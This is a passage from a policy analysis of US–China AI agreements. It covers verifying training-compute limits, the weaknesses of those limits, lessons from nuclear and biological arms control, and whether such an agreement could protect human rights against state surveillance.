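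Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes, unlike the technical methods, are ready to use, but nobody knows how reliable they would be. A government could confine a secret project to a small, loyal group, and that group can shrink as AI does more of the work. Someone who told foreign inspectors about a secret state project would risk prison in either country, unless the agreement protected them and their government honoured it.

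### A training limit in practice

Suppose the United States and China ban training runs above 10^26 operations. Each government first declares its large data centres and the serial numbers of their chips, and companies declare what the chips do. One company reports that 20,000 of the 50,000 H100s at a site trained a model for 60 days while the other 30,000 served customers. At 40% of the chips' top speed, the declared run used about 4 × 10^25 operations, well below the limit. Using all 50,000 chips would have put the run slightly over.

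Inspectors can confirm the declared training run by counting the chips and re-running random parts of the training record. They then have to find out what the other 30,000 chips did. If there are trustworthy records for those chips, examining a small sample would probably be enough. Otherwise, inspectors would have to rely on power readings, customer accounts and interviews.

Suppose the site used more electricity than its declared work should have needed. Faulty cooling could explain it, so an immediate accusation would be a mistake. Baker and colleagues suggest increasingly severe responses. Inspectors would ask for an explanation, then investigate the site more closely, and then request access they wouldn't normally get, such as to the company's code. In an extreme case, they could demand that the company switch off its chips during the investigation. Governments could also impose a partial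 penalty while the evidence was still unclear.

Each step would need a deadline, because a run of this size takes only two months and the company could finish the model and copy it while officials argued. Refusal to cooperate would also have to count as a breach, or a guilty government could keep inspectors out. If inspectors confirmed a violation, the other country could impose sanctions or resume its own training, but neither would undo the run.

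### Why training limits weaken over time

If algorithms keep improving at the rate Scher and colleagues estimate, work that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 1,100 in two years. Satellites that could find the larger data centre would probably miss the smaller one. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would then have to inspect more sites and more harmless work.

Distillation creates a similar problem, because it needs much less computing and produces small models that people can run on ordinary hardware. Inspecting data centres also does not reveal who has copied a finished model.

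Developers are also getting better at spreading training over several sites, and powerful hardware is becoming more common. By Baker and colleagues' figures, 100 high-end gaming cards have about as much computing power as 33 H100s, so about 50 cards would reach the level at which Scher and colleagues' treaty requires monitoring. Enforcing that rule strictly could mean monitoring gamers and small universities.

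Baker and colleagues conclude that limits probably can't keep a given ability out of reach indefinitely. The limits could still give defenders time to prepare before the ability spreads. An agreement designed for that purpose could tolerate some cheating with small models, but one meant to prevent even one catastrophic model could not.

### Lessons from nuclear and biological weapons

An AI agreement would need a search for undeclared data centres, because inspectors who look only where a government tells them to can miss violations. Before 1991, Iraq let the IAEA inspect its declared nuclear sites. After the Gulf War, inspectors discovered a large secret weapons programme, part of it in other buildings at a site they had been visiting for years. The agency now checks whether a country's declaration is complete as well as correct, and it has often learned of violations from national intelligence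 agencies. American and Chinese intelligence agencies would probably do much of the searching for undeclared data centres.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows how suspicion can last for years if nobody has a right to inspect. The Soviet Union joined the convention while secretly running an enormous weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992.

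Members of the convention now exchange forms about their laboratories and other relevant activities. The Georgetown Security Studies Review suggests that AI could combine this information with data on trade, funding and research. That might reveal a reason for concern, but inspectors would still have to visit the laboratory. An AI agreement should therefore let inspectors visit a suspicious site at short notice.

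### How soon the methods could be ready

Estimates of how soon rivals could check an agreement depend on what it would restrict. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* finds that existing hardware is enough to check some agreements, and that checking rules on AI in data centres looks possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says the more ambitious treaties depend on tools that "do not yet exist at governance grade", such as reliable metering inside chips and cryptographic proof of training.

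More realistic tests have begun. Amodo, an engineering firm, is building a pilot system to re-run work from a rack of H200 chips, according to its paper *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Another company, Lucid Computing, has set up racks of H100s for a government-funded team to attack, and the team publishes the failures too. Amodo sells this kind of engineering, so the attackers' results will be better evidence than its own optimistic claims. Amodo also reports that leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for slowing automated AI development.

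Chinese and Western researchers are working together on verification. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (November 2026), Shih, Song and colleagues call for research on methods that both countries could trust. In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), Panda draws on nuclear history to argue for doing the technical work before a political opportunity appears, and proposes an exchange between verification experts.

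The two governments could also start with rules that are easier to check. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. They also disagreed about inspection procedures. That August they signed a narrower treaty that banned tests in the air, in space and under water but allowed underground tests, which they had the most trouble detecting from abroad. A similar first agreement on AI could ban publishing dangerous model weights and require both countries to declare their largest data centres. Limits on training could wait until inspectors have better tools.

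## Can an agreement that includes China protect rights?

An AI agreement that includes China could protect people from dangers that China and other governments all fear, but it probably wouldn't stop the Chinese state from using AI for surveillance and censorship. China has accepted several international texts on AI that mention human rights, but none gives outsiders a way to enforce those provisions. The only AI treaty with detailed duties on rights doesn't include China and isn't yet in force.

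### Why safety is easier to agree on

The threat of retaliation helps to hold arms-control agreements together, but it does almost nothing to protect rights. If the United States and China agreed not to release AI agents that can shut down a power grid, the rule would protect people in both countries, and the United States could stop complying if China broke it. If they agreed to ban tracking protesters with facial recognition, China would give up a tool it values, while the United States would gain little directly and could hardly respond to a breach by spying on American protesters.

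In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), the political scientist Beth Simmons found that human rights treaties work mainly when a country's own citizens cite them in court or campaign on them. The effects were strongest in countries between dictatorship and stable democracy. A rights clause would therefore probably change little in China, where courts and campaigns have little independence, but it might help people in other countries that signed the same agreement.

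China and the United States also haven't accepted the same rights. The United States has ratified the UN covenant on civil and political rights, which covers free speech and privacy, but not the one on economic, social and cultural rights. China has ratified only the second.

### What the texts promise

UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI has the plainest wording on surveillance of any AI text that China has accepted. All 193 member states of the UN's cultural and scientific agency adopted it, and it states that governments and others should not use AI for "social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". The recommendation is not binding. It also doesn't define mass surveillance, so a government can describe its own camera surveillance as ordinary policing.

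In 2024 the United States and China co-sponsored two non-binding UN resolutions that differ in emphasis. The American-led one calls on countries to "refrain from or cease the use" of AI systems that can't comply with human rights law. The Chinese-led one is mainly about helping poorer countries build their AI abilities, and it calls for a "non-discriminatory business environment".

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention goes much further. Its text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), requires governments to protect privacy and equality when they or others use AI. If a system significantly affects someone's rights, that person must be able to get enough information to contest the decision and must have somewhere to complain. Each country must also set up independent oversight and consider banning uses that are incompatible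 with human rights.

The Council of Europe's AI convention has large exemptions. It doesn't cover national defence, and governments needn't apply it to activities that protect national security, although those activities must still respect international human rights law. Each government can either apply the convention's duties to private companies or use "other appropriate measures" instead. The EU and Norway chose to apply the duties and Ukraine chose other measures, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Countries must report on what they have done to a conference of the parties, but the convention sets no penalty for breaking it.

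The convention had 21 signatories by June 2026, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Israel, but in late October the EU was still the only one to have ratified it. It needs five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe member states, and takes effect more than three months after that. China can't sign because it took no part in the drafting. Once the convention is in force, the Council of Europe could invite China to join, but any single party could block the invitation.

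The WAICO agreement is worded more like China's UN resolution. The law professor Magliveras (2026) lists its four purposes: making human-centred AI available to all, creating a "non-discriminatory environment" for AI development, narrowing the gap in access to AI, and dealing with AI's risks. None of the four, as he describes them, mentions human rights. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) adds that the organisation respects "national sovereignty and civilizational diversity", a phrase a government could use to reject outside criticism. But China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says WAICO follows the purposes of the UN Charter, which include encouraging respect for human rights, so a member could raise the subject on that basis.

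The convention forbids discrimination against people, such as a recruitment program marking women down. But in the WAICO agreement and China's UN resolution, "non-discriminatory" describes the conditions for business and AI development, so the obvious target is an American ban on selling chips to Chinese companies.

China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative contains a similar shift. Its Chinese text calls for respecting the "rights and interests" of humanity (*renlei quanyi*) instead of using the standard Chinese term for human rights. Under the initiative, companies that sell AI abroad should also respect the buyer country's sovereignty and obey its laws. That would protect foreign governments from interference, but not citizens whose own government misuses the product.

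| Text | China's position | State surveillance | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation, 2021 | Accepted | Opposes mass surveillance | Non-binding |
| American-led UN resolution, 2024 | Co-sponsored | Covered only by general wording on human rights | Non-binding |
| Chinese-led UN resolution, 2024 | Proposed | Not a main subject | Non-binding |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Not a signatory | Opposes unlawful surveillance, with an exemption for national security | Binding, but not yet in force |
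| WAICO agreement, 2026 | Founder | Not among the stated purposes | Binding on members once in force |

### Surveillance in China and abroad

China's best-documented system of digital repression is in Xinjiang, where the state has detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. In 2019 Human Rights Watch published an analysis of an app that police there used. The app was connected to a central platform that gathered data from cameras, checkpoints, phones and official records and flagged people for officers to investigate. People could come under suspicion for using too much electricity or for having one of 51 network tools, including WhatsApp, on their phones. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that the detentions in Xinjiang may amount to crimes against humanity, a finding China rejected.

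Much of the platform seemed to run on simple "if this, then that" rules, so neither an agreement on frontier models nor a limit on training compute would affect such a system.

Authorities elsewhere in China also use facial recognition for political control. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, compared police purchases with records of unrest. It found that local authorities bought more facial recognition after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later protest. Companies that won the contracts also went on to develop more commercial software. Beijing therefore has both economic and political reasons to resist limits on surveillance.

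Chinese companies sell similar systems abroad. Steven Feldstein's *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019) found AI surveillance in at least 75 of 176 countries. Chinese companies had supplied it in 63 countries and American companies in 32. Feldstein counted all uses, including ordinary traffic policing, so the figures don't measure repression. The link to repression is closer in Uganda. In 2020, Ugandan police said a camera network from the Chinese company Huawei had helped them find some of the hundreds of people they arrested after protests over the detention of Bobi Wine, an opposition presidential candidate.

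In a second study, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), the same four economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy facial recognition from China, particularly in years of unrest. They found no such pattern in sales from the United States. This could mean that Chinese sellers seek out such governments, or that the governments choose the suppliers that scrutinize them least.

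### Security exemptions in the West

The convention requires information, a way to complain and independent oversight, and these are a fair test of any country's surveillance. Surveillance in Xinjiang fails all three in practice. China has a privacy law that restricts cameras in public places to public security purposes, but the police decide what counts as public security and the Communist Party controls the courts.

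Western governments do better on this test, though less well than their speeches suggest. The EU AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. It bans police from using live facial recognition in public, except to find missing people, prevent terrorist attacks and locate suspects in serious crimes. In most cases a court or independent authority must approve the use first. Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* cites an analysis that found the Act "riddled with far-reaching exceptions".

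Britain has no specific law on police facial recognition. The headline of a May 2026 analysis listed on Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights* page describes the technology's expansion as resting on "Police Policy, Not Statute". Ed Bridges, from Cardiff, sued South Wales Police over its use, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour, partly because officers had too much freedom to decide whom to look for and where. The victory was modest, since the police rewrote their policy and kept using the technology, but nobody in Xinjiang could have won such a case.

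In February 2026 the US Department of War demanded that Anthropic drop its bans on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the department blacklisted it as a national security risk, according to Olivier Alais, a fellow at Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy. A federal judge granted the company a preliminary injunction in March, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*. The dispute shows that one of the safeguards against mass surveillance was a restriction in a private contract, which officials tried to remove, though it doesn't show that the government was planning such surveillance.

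The Council of Europe convention largely does not apply to military AI. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) states that the organisation has documented Israel's use of automated tools in Gaza, some of which use AI. Israel has signed the convention, but signing places no new limit on those tools because the convention does not cover national defence.

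These exemptions weaken the Western negotiating position. If the United States and the EU insist on exempting national security, China can ask for the same exemption and apply it to its surveillance in Xinjiang, which it already calls counter-terrorism. The rule would then permit most of what it was meant to prevent.

### Moving work to places with weaker protection

Companies can also engage in regulatory arbitrage over rights, by moving work abroad that would cause problems at home. The best-documented case in AI is data labelling in Kenya. In late 2021 OpenAI hired Sama, a contractor based in San Francisco, to label passages describing violence, hate speech and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could train a filter for its models. Sama gave the work to employees in Nairobi. Billy Perrigo reported in TIME in January 2023 that they took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama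 $12.50. Workers told him that the material had traumatised them and the counselling was inadequate. Sama disputed parts of this account, including the pay figures, and ended the contract eight months early.

The federal minimum wage in the United States was $7.25 an hour, so Sama couldn't legally have paid those wages there. But that doesn't prove the companies chose Kenya for its weaker protection. Wages are lower in Kenya for many reasons, and Sama presented its work as a way to lift people out of poverty.

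China had no part in this case, and an agreement with Beijing wouldn't have prevented it. An American law making OpenAI, as the buyer, responsible for its contractors' working conditions wherever they were could have helped, because moving the work to Nairobi would then have saved the company less money. A market-access rule similarly reduces the benefit of moving engineers.

Companies that make surveillance products can avoid European rules in a similar way. The AI Act bans anyone from selling or using certain systems in the EU, such as software that infers the emotions of workers or schoolchildren. It doesn't ban a European company from building such a system and selling it only outside the EU, although separate export controls cover some surveillance technology. The Act also generally requires a company to get people's informed consent before it tests a high-risk system on them in real-world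 conditions, but the company could run the same trial in a country without that rule. Nobody has a reliable count of how often either happens.

### Should rights be a condition of any agreement?

Some critics think democracies shouldn't make AI agreements with China unless it accepts firm commitments on rights. Air Street Press, the publication of a technology investor, argued before the Bletchley summit in 2023 that China's AI rules serve political control and restrain companies but not the state. It warned that China would try to shape international rules to resemble its own, citing an internet standard promoted by Huawei that would have let network operators see and block what people were sharing. In CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Michael Caster of the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19 argues that institutions such as WAICO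 can make China's approach seem normal by training officials and setting standards, even if their founding texts are vague.

That is a good reason to be careful about technical standards, but a weaker reason to refuse every agreement, because refusing gives China little incentive to change. In January 1975 an American law took effect that denied normal trade terms to communist countries that restricted emigration. The Soviet Union responded by rejecting its trade agreement with the United States. Jewish emigration fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975, though the decline began before the law took effect and emigration recovered later in the decade. A strict condition on rights would also exclude many countries besides China, and while China stayed out, its developers could keep publishing the weights of dangerous models.

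China and many poorer countries reply that this idea of rights is too narrow. A family without a doctor may care more about a free medical chatbot than about rules on facial recognition. Their view has some basis in international law. The UN covenant on economic, social and cultural rights includes a right to benefit from scientific progress, and in 1986 the General Assembly declared development a human right by 146 votes to one, with the United States against. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the think tank CEIAS, thinks WAICO appeals to countries because it offers AI abilities they lack.

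Governments often claim the right to development for themselves, but the 1986 declaration gives it to people as well as nations. It also calls on governments to remove obstacles to development that come from violations of civil and political rights, so it doesn't justify giving up free speech in exchange for data centres. "Access to technology" can also mean access to a camera network for finding protesters. Still, one text can cover both development and civil rights, as UNESCO's Recommendation does. Guey and colleagues scored it +1, on the same side of their scale as WAICO, because of its emphasis on development.

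The remaining option is to negotiate safety and rights separately. The United States and the Soviet Union did this in 1972, when they limited nuclear missiles while the Soviet Union was imprisoning dissidents. This is probably the best approach for a ban on publishing the weights of dangerous models, because the ban would protect people under both governments and linking it to talks on censorship would delay it for years.

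But safety rules can damage rights. Suppose an agreement required every chatbot company to record users' questions and report anyone who seemed to be planning an attack. Those records could help American police find someone making a biological weapon, but they could also help Chinese police find someone organising a strike. China's content tests for chatbots already count threats to state power as a safety risk, so a safety agreement would need to list the harms it covers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It would also need to keep users' names and political opinions out of the reports that governments exchange.

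Separate talks on rights may also never happen once the safety agreement exists. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 is one model for keeping some connection between the two. The Soviet Union wanted recognition of Europe's post-war borders, and Western governments got non-binding promises on human rights in the same document. Moscow broke many of those promises and jailed people who formed groups to monitor its compliance. But the groups could point to a text their own government had signed, and foreign governments raised the cases at follow-up meetings for years. An AI agreement could similarly restate the promise on mass surveillance that China accepted at UNESCO and schedule regular meetings to review it, without making the safety rules depend on the result.
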